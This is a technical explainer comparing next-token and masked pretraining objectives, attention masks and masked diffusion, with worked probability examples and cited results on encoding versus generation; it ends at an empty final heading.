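# How the pretraining objective shapes what a language model can be used for: encoding and generation

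## Objectives, attention masks and architectures

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it on a large body of ordinary writing to predict some parts of the text from other parts, then adapt it to jobs such as sorting reviews, searching documents or answering questions. The first stage is called pretraining, and its prediction task, together with the loss that scores the predictions, is the pretraining objective. Two objectives have dominated the field since 2018. Next-token prediction, or causal language modelling (CLM), trains the model to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. OpenAI's GPT models are the best-known models trained this way. Masked language modelling (MLM), which Google's BERT made famous, hides some pieces and trains the model to predict them from the text on both sides.

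GPT-style models generate text well, while BERT-style models are mostly used to turn text into numbers that a classifier or search engine can use. The difference in pretraining objective could explain these different uses, but so could other differences between BERT and GPT.

### Tokens, vectors and training

Before a model can process a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. Common words are usually one token each, so the examples below treat every word as a single token.

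Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position in the text. In the smaller version of BERT, the list has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (12 in that model). In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at each position with information from the vectors at other positions. A network with this design is called a transformer. The last layer produces one vector per position, which represents the token in its context. An output layer can convert any of these vectors into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

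Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower a loss. For token prediction the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1. The right tokens come from the text itself, so pretraining needs no human labels.

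Fine-tuning needs labelled data. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard way to classify reviews as positive or negative: remove the output layer that predicted tokens, put a small classifier on top of the vectors, and train the network and classifier together on labelled reviews. One can also freeze the pretrained network and train only the classifier, which tests more directly what the vectors already contain.

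### The two losses on one sentence

Take the sentence "Heavy rain flooded the valley", with tokens $x_1$ to $x_5$ and a start symbol $x_0$ in front. The next-token loss is

$$L_{\text{CLM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Every token contributes a term to the loss. The model predicts "Heavy" from the start symbol alone, "rain" from "Heavy", and so on up to "valley", which it predicts from the four words before it. The product of the probabilities it assigns to these tokens is the probability of the whole sentence, so the sum of the loss terms is exactly the sentence's negative log-probability.

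For the masked loss, let $A$ be the set of hidden positions and $\bar{x}$ the sentence with a mask token at each of them:

$$L_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i \in A} \log p(x_i \mid \bar{x})$$

If training hides "flooded", the input is "Heavy rain ___ the valley" and the loss has one term, for predicting "flooded" from the two words on each side. If training also hides "rain", the input becomes "Heavy ___ ___ the valley" and the loss has two terms, each conditioned on the same three visible words. The model therefore predicts each hidden word without using the other, a drawback that Xiao and Zhu point out.

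Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, select 15 percent of the tokens for prediction and compute the loss on all the selected tokens. They replace 80 percent of these with the mask token and 10 percent with random tokens, and leave the remaining 10 percent unchanged. They do this because the mask token never appears in fine-tuning, and a network that had learned to predict only at mask tokens would be poorly prepared for text without any. Masked diffusion models, a more recent relative, train at every masking rate from none to all.

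Masked next-token prediction (MNTP) keeps the blank and the two-sided context of masked prediction, but predicts the missing token from the vector one position earlier. The model predicts "flooded" from the vector at "rain", just as a next-token model would. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to retrain existing next-token models, because the vector at each position in such a model already serves to predict the following token. *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) uses it to train one network on both tasks at once. Since the output at position $k$ always refers to the token at $k+1$, switching tasks means changing only the input, the scored positions and the attention mask. *Dual-objective Language Models* (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025) proves that the shifted form is as expressive as the ordinary one.

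The table shows the three objectives at each position, with "flooded" as the hidden token. Under the two masked objectives, every position can attend to all of "Heavy rain ___ the valley".

| Position | What it may read in next-token prediction | Scored: next-token | Scored: masked | Scored: MNTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, start | start symbol | Heavy | – | – |
| 1, Heavy | start to "Heavy" | rain | – | – |
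| 2, rain | start to "rain" | flooded | – | flooded |
| 3, flooded (or blank) | start to "flooded" | the | flooded | – |
| 4, the | start to "the" | valley | – | – |
| 5, valley | whole sentence | – | – | – |

### Prefixes and spans

Prefix language modelling splits the text at some point, usually a random one. With the split after "rain", the model reads "Heavy rain" bidirectionally and then predicts "flooded", "the" and "valley" one at a time. For a split after token $k$ the loss is the next-token loss without its first $k$ terms:

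$$L_{\text{prefix}} = -\sum_{i=k+1}^{5} \log p(x_i \mid x_0, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Each scored token still depends only on the tokens before it, but within the prefix, the vector at "Heavy" can now use information from "rain".

Span corruption removes short stretches of text, puts a numbered placeholder in each gap, and trains the model to write the missing text. Given "Heavy (gap 1) the valley", the model must produce "(gap 1) rain flooded (gap 2)", where the last placeholder marks the end. The loss is $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged input and $y$ is the output. As in masked modelling, the model sees the text on both sides of each gap, but it writes the missing text from left to right, so its prediction of "flooded" can depend on "rain" even though both words were missing from the input. Google's T5 is the best-known model trained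 with this objective.

### Attention masks, and why the answer must stay hidden

In attention, the network computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. The better the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, the more weight position $i$ gives to the value at $j$. An attention mask is an extra term in that calculation. In the notation of Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, it is a matrix $M$ that the network adds to the match scores before it converts them to weights:

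$$\text{weights} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, and $d$ is the length of each query and key vector. A mask entry of 0 leaves the score unchanged, while an entry of minus infinity makes the attention weight exactly zero, so no information passes from $j$ to $i$.

A single rule from *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) covers all the usual attention masks. Position $i$ can attend to position $j$ if and only if $j \le \max(i, b)$, where $b$ is the length of a bidirectional stretch at the start of the text. When $b = 0$, the mask is causal, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. When $b$ equals the length of the text, every position attends to every other. Intermediate values of $b$ give the prefix mask.

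Next-token prediction in its usual form depends on the causal mask. Without the mask, every position could read the whole sentence during training. The vector at "rain" has to predict "flooded", which is the next token in the input, so attention could learn to copy it from there. The loss would fall almost to zero, but the network would have learned to copy the next token, which is useless during generation because that token does not exist yet.

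Blocking only the direct connection from "rain" to "flooded" would not help. If "rain" can still attend to "valley", the first layer can copy information about "flooded" into the vector at "valley", and the second layer can copy it from there into the vector at "rain". This is what Devlin and colleagues mean when they write that bidirectional conditioning would let each word indirectly "see itself" in a network of several layers. The two ways to avoid this are to mask everything to the right, as GPT does, or to remove the answer from the input, as BERT does. The same problem explains why prefix models put no loss on the prefix. Its tokens can attend to their own targets, as Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*.

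Even so, next-token prediction doesn't require a causal mask, though the mask saves computation. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers to predict the next token without one, by giving the network only the text so far and letting all positions within it read each other. The network processes "Heavy rain" to predict "flooded", then processes "Heavy rain flooded" from scratch to predict "the". The token being predicted is never in the input, so it can't leak. But the computation for a text of $n$ tokens grows with $n^3$, compared with $n^2$ for a causal model, which computes each position's keys and values once and keeps them.

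### What the vector at "bank" can contain

The mask also sets a hard limit on what information each vector can hold. In "The bank was steep and muddy", the vector at "bank" under a causal mask depends only on "The" and "bank", so in every layer it is identical to the vector at "bank" in "The bank was closed on Sunday". It can encode how likely "bank" is to mean a riverside or a financial institution given those two words, but it cannot include the later words that show which is meant. Under a bidirectional mask, the vector at "bank" can draw on "steep" and "muddy" from the first layer on, so it can differ greatly between the two sentences. Whether it does depends on training, because the mask only makes the information available.

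The causal model still has the information at later positions. The vector at "steep" can combine "bank" with "steep", and the vector at "muddy" can draw on the whole sentence. That is enough to predict the seventh token, because the prediction comes from the last position, and it may be enough to classify the sentence if the classifier uses the last vector. The limit matters when a task needs the right answer at the word's own position, as in tagging or marking where an answer begins, and when a user averages the vectors of all positions into one vector for the whole text. Devlin and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018, calling left-to-right models sub-optimal for tasks on whole sentences and potentially very harmful for tasks on single tokens.

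Reading the last vector has its own weakness, because that vector has to represent the whole text but depends heavily on whichever token comes last. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) tested the next-token model Mistral-7B, without any further training, on sentences that began alike and differed in meaning only towards the end. The task was to identify which of two sentences was closer to a third. The last vector did well on the clean sentences but failed when one random token was appended to each.

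Their remedy was to feed the text in twice and use only the vectors from the second copy. In "The bank was steep and muddy. The bank was steep and muddy", the second "bank" comes after the first "muddy", so its vector can draw on the entire sentence even with a causal mask. To test whether vectors for early words contained information about later ones, Springer and colleagues built sentences with identical openings and different endings and compared only the vectors over the second copy of the opening. These vectors were usually closer together when the endings were similar, which could only happen if they held information about the endings. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) has since applied the trick to GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, so that a method for studying vectors in context can treat them like bidirectional models.

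The limit can matter for generation too. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) points out that keys in a causal model stay fixed once computed. Later positions therefore attend to a key for "bank" that was computed before "steep" appeared. The paper illustrates the problem with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first parse. In "The old man the boats", the key at "man" is computed when "man" still looks like a noun. The words that make it a verb can't change that key, so the correction has to be computed at later positions.

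### Three choices in one package

"BERT-style" and "GPT-style" each refer to a combination of objective, attention mask and architecture. Architecture here means the arrangement of the layers, and the names for it are misleading. An encoder-decoder model has two stacks of layers, one that reads the input bidirectionally and one that writes the output causally while attending to the first stack's output. Encoder-only and decoder-only models each have a single stack, and they differ in little more than the mask. Devlin and colleagues explain in a footnote that people call the bidirectional transformer an encoder, and the left-context-only version a decoder because it can generate text. They built the smaller BERT to the same size as the first GPT, and describe the two as nearly identical in architecture apart from the mask. Wang and colleagues, however, count causal and prefix-masked decoders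 as two architectures, although the layers are the same.

The objective is only one possible reason why the smaller BERT averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tasks and GPT averaged 75.1. The two models also used different attention masks. BERT had a second pretraining task, judging whether one sentence really followed another, and its training text included Wikipedia as well as books. An ablation in the BERT paper removes some of these differences.

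The attention mask can change while the objective and architecture stay the same. Dong and colleagues trained a single transformer, with one set of parameters, to fill in hidden tokens under several masks. They used a bidirectional mask a third of the time, a prefix mask another third, and a one-directional mask the rest, split equally between left-to-right and right-to-left. Hiding tokens does not by itself give a model context from both sides. Under the left-to-right mask, the model could use only "Heavy rain" to fill the blank in "Heavy rain ___ the valley".

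Artetxe and colleagues distinguish bidirectional attention from bidirectional context. Bidirectional attention means that all positions in some block can attend to each other. Bidirectional context means that the prediction of a token depends on text both before and after it. A model can have bidirectional context without bidirectional attention. In "Heavy rain flooded the valley", they hide "flooded" and move the blank to the end of the input, so the network processes "Heavy rain the valley ___" with the blank still labeled as the third position. Under a purely causal mask, the blank can then attend to all four remaining words, while "rain" cannot attend to "valley". CM3, a model from Meta, works in much the same way.

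| Model | Objective | Bidirectional attention | Bidirectional context | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | next-token prediction | no | no | decoder-only |
| Prefix model | prefix language modelling | within the prefix | no | decoder-only or encoder-decoder |
| CM3 | next-token prediction, with hidden pieces moved to the end | no | for the hidden pieces | decoder-only |
| BERT | masked language modelling | yes | yes | encoder-only |
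| T5 | span corruption | in the encoder | yes | encoder-decoder |

BERT and GPT differ in both kinds of bidirectionality, so comparing them cannot show which kind matters. Prefix models and CM3 each change only one.

### How many tokens carry a loss

The objectives also differ in how much of the text counts towards the loss. Wang and colleagues trained on sequences of 626 tokens. With next-token prediction, all 626 count. With prefix modelling and a random split, half count on average. With span corruption that removes 15 percent of the text in spans of about three tokens, 18 percent count.

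The difference between 15 and 18 percent comes from placeholder tokens. The 626 tokens include about 569 tokens of real text, of which masking removes about 85, or 15 percent, in 28 spans. Each removed span adds one placeholder to the input and another to the output. This makes roughly 512 tokens to read and 114 to write, and 114 is 18 percent of 626. BERT predicts 15 percent of its tokens. Some later masked models predict more for part of their training. Charpentier and Samuel, for example, start at 30 percent and come down to 15.

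These shares complicate every comparison between objectives because two models can process the same amount of text or be scored on the same number of tokens, but seldom both. Wang and colleagues matched the text, because this fixes the amount of computation, and regarded the different shares as inherent to the objectives. Each of their models processed 168 billion tokens, which gave 168 billion scored predictions for next-token prediction and about 30 billion for span corruption. Such an experiment measures the combined effect of an objective and its share, so it cannot by itself show whether a masked model fell behind because of what it predicted or because it predicted so few tokens. Architectures are similarly difficult to compare. To equalise computation, Wang and colleagues had to give their encoder-decoder models 11 billion parameters and their decoder-only models 4.8 billion.

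### Encoding, generation and the tests for each

Encoding means using a model's internal vectors. A classifier may use the vector at one special position. A search engine may compare a single vector for the query with one for each document. To extract an answer from a passage, Devlin and colleagues compare the vector at every word with learned "start" and "end" vectors and choose the highest-scoring span of words. Generation means using the output probabilities to produce text, token by token or in some other order. Ranking given continuations by their probability tests the same ability, although the model produces no text.

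Six benchmarks recur in the research:

- GLUE is a collection of English tasks on single sentences and sentence pairs, such as judging sentiment, grammaticality or paraphrase.
- MNLI, the largest task in GLUE with 392,000 training examples, asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
- SQuAD has about 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, and the model must mark the stretch of the passage that answers each.
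- MS MARCO, from Microsoft, pairs real search-engine queries with passages, and serves to train and test search.
- MTEB scores text vectors on 56 datasets, among them retrieval, clustering, classification and sentence similarity.
- HellaSwag gives the opening of a description of an everyday scene and four continuations, and the model's choice is the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

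The first five usually test encoding, after fine-tuning or, for MTEB, sometimes without it. Researchers usually use HellaSwag for zero-shot evaluation, in which the model gets a prompt and no training on the task. But the ability a benchmark tests depends on how it is run. For example, Artetxe and colleagues also ran MNLI as a prompt, without fine-tuning a classifier. The prompt contained the first sentence, the word "right?", a gap, and then the second sentence, and they compared the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Also" in the gap.

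## What each objective implies in theory

To generate text, a model needs a probability for every possible text and a procedure that draws texts with those probabilities. Next-token prediction provides both by construction. BERT-style masked training doesn't guarantee either one, although a change to its loss fixes this. The theory of encoding is less settled, and its results rest on assumptions that real models often violate.

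### Next-token prediction and the chain rule

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any text into one factor per token:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

This is an identity, so it requires no assumptions about language. Conversely, if the factors on the right come from any conditional distributions that each sum to one, their products form a valid distribution over whole texts.

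Suppose a next-token model is defined over two-token texts, where each token is A or B, and gives $p(x_1{=}A) = 0.7$, $p(x_2{=}A \mid x_1{=}A) = 0.8$ and $p(x_2{=}A \mid x_1{=}B) = 0.2$. The four texts then have probabilities 0.56 (AA), 0.14 (AB), 0.06 (BA) and 0.24 (BB), which sum to one. Sampling draws the first token and then the second given the first, so it produces AB with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the same probability the model assigns to AB. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the same product, so training, scoring and sampling all use the same distribution.

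Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, reach the same conclusion by counting. A joint distribution over $L$ positions with a vocabulary of size $|V|$ is determined by $|V|^L - 1$ independent numbers, and a next-token model specifies exactly that many (three in the example). Its predictions therefore cannot contradict each other, even before training.

The only assumption here is that the model predicts each token from earlier tokens alone, as every GPT-style model does. This guarantees a consistent distribution but not a useful one, since even an untrained network defines a valid distribution, mostly over gibberish. Filling a gap also takes a lot of computation, because it requires computing the probability of the whole text with each candidate token in the gap. In the model above, this gives $p(x_1{=}A \mid x_2{=}B)$ = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37.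 With BERT's vocabulary, a single gap would have about 30,000 candidates.

### Masked predictions can contradict each other

A masked model gives the gap-filling probabilities directly. Suppose that one has learned these four for the two-position texts:

| Visible token | Prediction for the hidden token |
|---|---|
| $x_2 = A$ | $p(x_1{=}A) = 0.8$ |
| $x_2 = B$ | $p(x_1{=}A) = 0.5$ |
| $x_1 = A$ | $p(x_2{=}A) = 0.8$ |
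| $x_1 = B$ | $p(x_2{=}A) = 0.2$ |

Each row is a sensible distribution, but no joint distribution fits all four. Suppose BB has a weight of 1. The second row makes AB equally likely, so AB also has a weight of 1. The fourth row makes BA a quarter as likely as BB, so BA has a weight of 0.25. AA must then have a weight of 1 by the first row, which makes it four times as likely as BA, but a weight of 4 by the third row, which makes it four times as likely as AB.

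The odds ratio expresses the conflict in one number. If a joint distribution $q$ existed, it would have a single value of

$$\frac{q_{AA}\, q_{BB}}{q_{AB}\, q_{BA}}$$

The predictions for position 1 give odds of 4 when the other token is A and 1 when it is B, for an odds ratio of 4. The predictions for position 2 give odds of 4 and 0.25, for an odds ratio of 16.

Young and colleagues trace such conflicts to the surplus of conditionals. Even with only one hidden token at a time, a masked model specifies $L(|V|^L - |V|^{L-1})$ free numbers, which is four in the example, one more than a joint distribution has. The masked loss scores the prediction for each position separately, so nothing forces the extra number to be consistent with the other three.

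A perfect masked model would still be consistent, because all its conditionals would match those of the real text distribution. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives the simple case of a masked model that takes its conditionals from exact counts of short word sequences and is consistent because the counts are. The contradictions in trained models are therefore a kind of training error, and their size has to be measured.

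*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two odds ratios as the logarithm of their ratio. The example above scores ln(16/4) = 1.39. The paper tested 300 random pairs of positions per model in MS MARCO text, with replacement tokens from the model's own top 50 predictions. The average size of the score was 0.64 for the smaller BERT and 0.80 for the larger, which means that the two odds ratios differed by factors of about 1.9 and 2.2. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two later masked models, scored between the two BERTs. GPT-2, a next-token model, scored exactly zero, as the chain rule requires.

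Such conflicts can change a model's answers. Young and colleagues tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model trained partly on span corruption, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. They posed the same questions under different masking patterns, and two patterns led to different answers 14 percent of the time on average.

A masked model can still be sampled from by repeatedly masking a random position and drawing a new token for it. Sana and colleagues prove that this process converges to a unique distribution if every token always has a nonzero probability. But if the model's conditional predictions contradict each other, that distribution cannot match all of them. In the example, the model gives A in position 1 a probability of 0.8 when position 2 holds A and 0.5 when it holds B, while the corresponding probabilities in the resulting distribution are 0.85 and 0.43.

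### The repair: training at every masking rate

Masked diffusion language models train on the same kind of prediction but define a proper distribution over texts. The derivation takes four steps.

The chain rule holds for any order of the positions, so a model can generate text in any fixed order $\sigma$, starting from a fully masked text and filling in one position at a time. Each prediction uses the positions already filled, on either side. Every fixed order gives a valid distribution $p_\sigma$, for the same reason that left-to-right order does.

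In the two-position example, this needs two more predictions, for a text with both positions hidden. Let them be $p(x_1{=}A) = 0.7$ and $p(x_2{=}A) = 0.6$. Together with the four contradictory predictions, they give:

| Text | Position 1 first | Position 2 first | Order chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AB | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| BA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| BB | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

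The two orders disagree because the conditionals do. The second step is to choose the order at random, which averages the two columns into a single valid distribution, $p_{\text{mix}}$. Its negative log-probability is hard to compute for a long text, because the number of orders is $n!$. But the average of negative logarithms is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

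$$-\log p_{\text{mix}}(x) \le \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[-\log p_\sigma(x)\right]$$

For AA the left side is −ln 0.52 = 0.654 and the right side is 0.657. The two sides are equal when all orders give a text the same probability. *Autoregressive Diffusion Model for Graph Generation* (2023) states the bound in this random-order form.

The third step turns the average over orders into an average over masks. A random order passes through every number of hidden tokens once, from $n$ down to 1. When $m$ tokens are hidden, all sets of that size are equally likely, and so is each hidden token as the next to be filled. Write $H$ for the set of hidden positions, since A is now a token, and $\bar{x}$ for the masked text as before. The right side of the bound becomes

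$$\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m}\, \mathbb{E}_{|H|=m}\left[\sum_{i \in H} -\log p(x_i \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

The inner sum is the ordinary masked loss over all $m$ hidden positions. It is multiplied by $1/m$ because generation fills only one of those positions at that point.

The last step replaces the exact count $m$ with a masking rate $t$. Draw $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and hide each token independently with probability $t$. Weighting the loss by $1/t$ reproduces the factor $1/m$ exactly, because

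$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t} \binom{n}{m} t^m (1-t)^{n-m}\, dt = \frac{1}{m}$$

The result is the masked diffusion bound, here in the form that Samuel and Charpentier use for training:

$$-\log p_{\text{mix}}(x) \le \int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{H}\left[\sum_{i \in H} -\log p(x_i \mid \bar{x})\right] dt$$

*Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved that the diffusion loss and the random-order loss are equivalent. It also showed that the network does not need the masking rate as an input, since the right prediction depends only on the visible tokens. The network can therefore be an ordinary BERT-like transformer.

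The guarantee assumes that the model fills one position at a time, but practical systems often fill several at once to save time. It is also weaker than the guarantee for next-token models, whose exact log-likelihood can be computed in one pass through the network. Masked diffusion gives only an upper bound on the loss, and estimating that bound requires sampling masks. The weight also makes training noisy, because it grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) drops the weight during training to reduce this noise and restores it for evaluation.

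### What a fixed masking rate misses

BERT's loss has the same inner sum, but BERT always hides about 15 percent of the tokens. In a text of 100 tokens, it learns to predict with about 85 visible. Filling the text from scratch in a random order takes 100 predictions, and 85 of them have fewer than 85 visible tokens, conditions BERT never trains for. The bound includes all of these conditions, and the weight $1/t$ makes every masking rate count equally, because a lower rate puts proportionally fewer tokens in the sum.

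When most of the text is visible, some mistakes also barely raise the loss. Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose, and a model has learned both perfectly but treats code as 90 percent of all text. When 85 of every 100 tokens are visible, they make it clear whether the text is code or prose, so the wrong proportions change almost none of the model's predictions and the loss stays close to its minimum. But when the model generates text with no prompt, it writes code 90 percent of the time instead of 50.

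Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, prove that a model can have near-minimal loss and still learn the wrong joint distribution, even when all its conditionals are consistent. If the model gets the proportions of different kinds of text wrong, the excess loss shrinks exponentially as the smallest number of visible tokens grows, while the error in the joint distribution stays the same. Their proof assumes that any large enough set of visible tokens identifies the kind of text almost with certainty. This is plausible for distinguishing code from prose, but less so for genres that share most of their vocabulary.

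They also trained a small model on artificial data with 63 variables and two kinds of sequence. When at least 31 variables were always visible, the theory predicted that halving the error in the proportions would take about 1.1 billion training steps, and no run halved it within 100,000. When one mask in ten left only a single variable visible, exact gradient descent halved the error in 776 steps. The model had only the proportions left to learn, so these results show the mechanism but do not estimate its importance in BERT.

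Cai and Shi prove that a masked loss can control the error in the joint distribution for every possible dataset only if it sometimes hides the whole text. Their result also requires the loss to score the hidden tokens jointly, whereas BERT and masked diffusion models score them separately. Masked diffusion limits the joint error in a different way. Its loss contains every factor of the chain rule in every order, so it exceeds its best possible value by at least the divergence between the real text distribution and $p_{\text{mix}}$. A model that got the proportions of code and prose badly wrong would have a higher loss at high masking rates.

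### A theory of classification based on shared targets

A model encodes text well if a simple classifier can read a label off its vectors. *Look Ahead or Look Around?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared the two objectives on encoding and generation, starting with two models of similar size. The masked model averaged 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for the next-token model. The next-token model was better at generation, with a perplexity of 22.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 34.1 for the masked model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.

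To explain the classification gap, they replace cross-entropy with a simpler loss, which raises the score of the correct token and penalises large scores for unrelated ones. Minimising that loss is equivalent to factorising a matrix with a row for every context and a column for every target token. Each entry is the probability that the two occur together, divided by the square root of the product of their separate probabilities. With $D$ numbers per vector, the best factorisation keeps the $D$ largest singular values, which measure the strongest patterns in the matrix. For a frozen network with a linear classifier on top, they prove that

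$$\text{classification error} \le c_1 \sum_{j > D} \sigma_j^4 + c_2\, \alpha$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the $j$-th largest singular value, $\alpha$ is the probability that a context and its target token belong to different classes, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

The singular values depend on how well shared targets connect the contexts. If two reviews both have "delicious" as a likely hidden word, training pulls their vectors together. When contexts from the same class form many separate groups, many singular values stay large, and vectors with a limited number of dimensions cannot capture them all.

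Zhang and colleagues calculate the singular values for an artificial language in which every class has its own set of tokens at every position. With next-token prediction, a context of three tokens connects only to tokens in the fourth position, so each combination of class and position is an island. For $r$ classes and $s$ positions, $rs$ singular values equal 1. Masked prediction links each context to targets at many positions, and only $r$ singular values stay at 1, one for each class. The others fall to

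$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{\rho\,(s - 1)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the masking rate. For 100 positions and a rate of 15 percent this is 0.24, and its fourth power, which enters the error bound, is 0.003.

This result depends on the artificial language, in which next-token contexts of different lengths share no targets. In real text they do share targets, because words recur at all positions. If each class in the artificial language used the same tokens at every position, both objectives would have $r$ singular values of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the predicted difference would vanish. The theory also treats $\alpha$ as negligible, but words like "the" occur in every class. Finally, the theory compares upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error.

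According to this theory, masked training benefits from predicting many positions from one context, and seeing text on both sides is not essential. If so, next-token models should classify better when they also predict further ahead. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a "diversity-enhanced" loss, which trains the model to predict one of the next two tokens, chosen at random. They trained 16-layer models on the Pile, a large mixed text collection, and fine-tuned them. The GLUE average rose from 74.1 to 76.0, and accuracy on MNLI test data similar to its training text rose from 78.2 to 80.5, although the score on one sentiment task fell slightly. The gain supports the idea that varied targets help, but it is much smaller than the 7.7-point gap between the original two models, though that gap comes from a separate comparison.

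### Context lengths the model never trained on

Zhang and colleagues point out that a masked model with a fixed masking rate is always trained with the same share of the text visible, whereas left-to-right generation starts with almost none. In their measurements, a masked model gave the correct next token especially low probability after short contexts.

Their theorem bounds the generation loss of each kind of model. The bound for next-token models contains only the training error. The bound for masked models has extra terms that grow with

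$$w_k = \left(s(1-\rho)\right)^3 - (k-1)^3$$

which compares the number of visible tokens in training, $s(1-\rho)$, with the $k-1$ tokens available when the model predicts token $k$. For a text of 100 tokens at a rate of 15 percent, the difference disappears only when 85 tokens are already in place.

The cubic terms arise because the proof assumes linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so its output can grow with the number of tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the attention weights at each position sum to one, and the penalty need not be cubic. The theorem again compares only upper bounds. Its qualitative point does not depend on these details. Most generation steps happen under conditions that training left out, as with BERT's fixed masking rate.

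The "variable-length" loss draws the masking rate at random from 15 to 30 percent. On held-out text from the Pile, perplexity was 59.6 with a fixed rate of 15 percent, 50.2 with a fixed rate of 30 percent and 45.1 with the variable rate. The variable rate averages 22.5 percent, which is between the two fixed rates, so the amount of masking alone cannot explain why it did better than both. The model never trained on a nearly empty context, so this is a small step towards the full range of rates that masked diffusion uses.

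### Guarantees that cover both kinds of context

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, asks what any accurate token predictor must have learned, whether its context is the preceding text or the visible text around a mask. Wang assumes the output layer that language models generally use, in which the probability of token $v$ in context $X$ is proportional to $\exp(E_v^{\top} \Theta(X))$. $\Theta(X)$ is the network's vector for the context, and $E_v$ is a fixed vector for the token, called its embedding.

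The first guarantee concerns embeddings. Let $h(v, w)$ be the Hellinger distance between the contexts in which $v$ and $w$ occur, which is 0 if the two tokens occur in identical contexts with the same frequencies and 1 if their contexts never overlap. Let $\epsilon$ be the average divergence between the true and predicted token distributions. Then

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-b \lVert E_v - E_w \rVert^2}} - \delta \;\le\; h(v, w) \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-B \lVert E_v - E_w \rVert^2}} + \delta, \qquad \delta = \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\min(p(v), p(w))}}$$

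where $b$ and $B$ are positive constants that depend on the trained model. Tokens with similar contexts must have similar embeddings, and tokens with different contexts must not. A further theorem shows that a standard clustering method can then recover groups of related tokens, provided that the groups are well separated.

This guarantee requires a very small prediction error. Since $h$ never exceeds 1, the bounds are uninformative once $\delta$ reaches 1. A token of average frequency in BERT's vocabulary makes up one in 30,000 tokens, so $\epsilon$ would have to be well below 0.00003. The bounds are uninformative even for most tokens in Wang's simulation, which used only 48 token types. The best model had an $\epsilon$ of 0.074, which gives $\delta \approx 1.9$ for a token of average frequency. Yet in a simulated next-token model, the distances between embeddings had a rank correlation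 of 0.79 with the true distances between contexts. The mechanism seems to work under much looser conditions than the proof requires.

The guarantee for classification concerns a linear classifier on $\Theta(X)$. The classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by an amount that depends on the number of labelled examples, the prediction error $\epsilon$, how tightly the embeddings of tokens that favour the same class cluster together, and how well the label agrees with the tokens that could fill the position. This agreement matters most. In "traveled to Jordan", other place names also fit the final position, and together they are evidence that "Jordan" is a location. Such agreement seems plausible for labels like that but doubtful for sentiment, because "good" and "bad" both fit after "The film was".

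This theorem holds for both objectives, but it compares each model only with the best classifier that has the same context, so the two models may still differ in how well they classify. The best classifier with two-sided context is never worse than the best with one-sided context. In "Jordan scored thirty points", it is much better, because no text comes before the name and the text after it shows that Jordan is a person. In practice the difference is smaller, because classifiers usually take vectors that include the word itself as input, whereas the theorem covers only vectors computed without it.

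Wang's guarantee for generation covers only causal contexts. It ensures that, on average, at least a fraction $1 - C\epsilon$ of generated tokens are plausible continuations. The constant $C$ limits how much more often any context may appear in the model's output than in the training text. $C$ can be very large for long texts. If a model overestimates the probability of each of 1,000 tokens by 1 percent, it overestimates the probability of the whole text by a factor of about 21,000. The proof also requires each context to have at most $k$ plausible next tokens, each with probability at least $1/k$. Real text does not meet this condition because it has many rare but acceptable continuations.

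### What only experiments can settle

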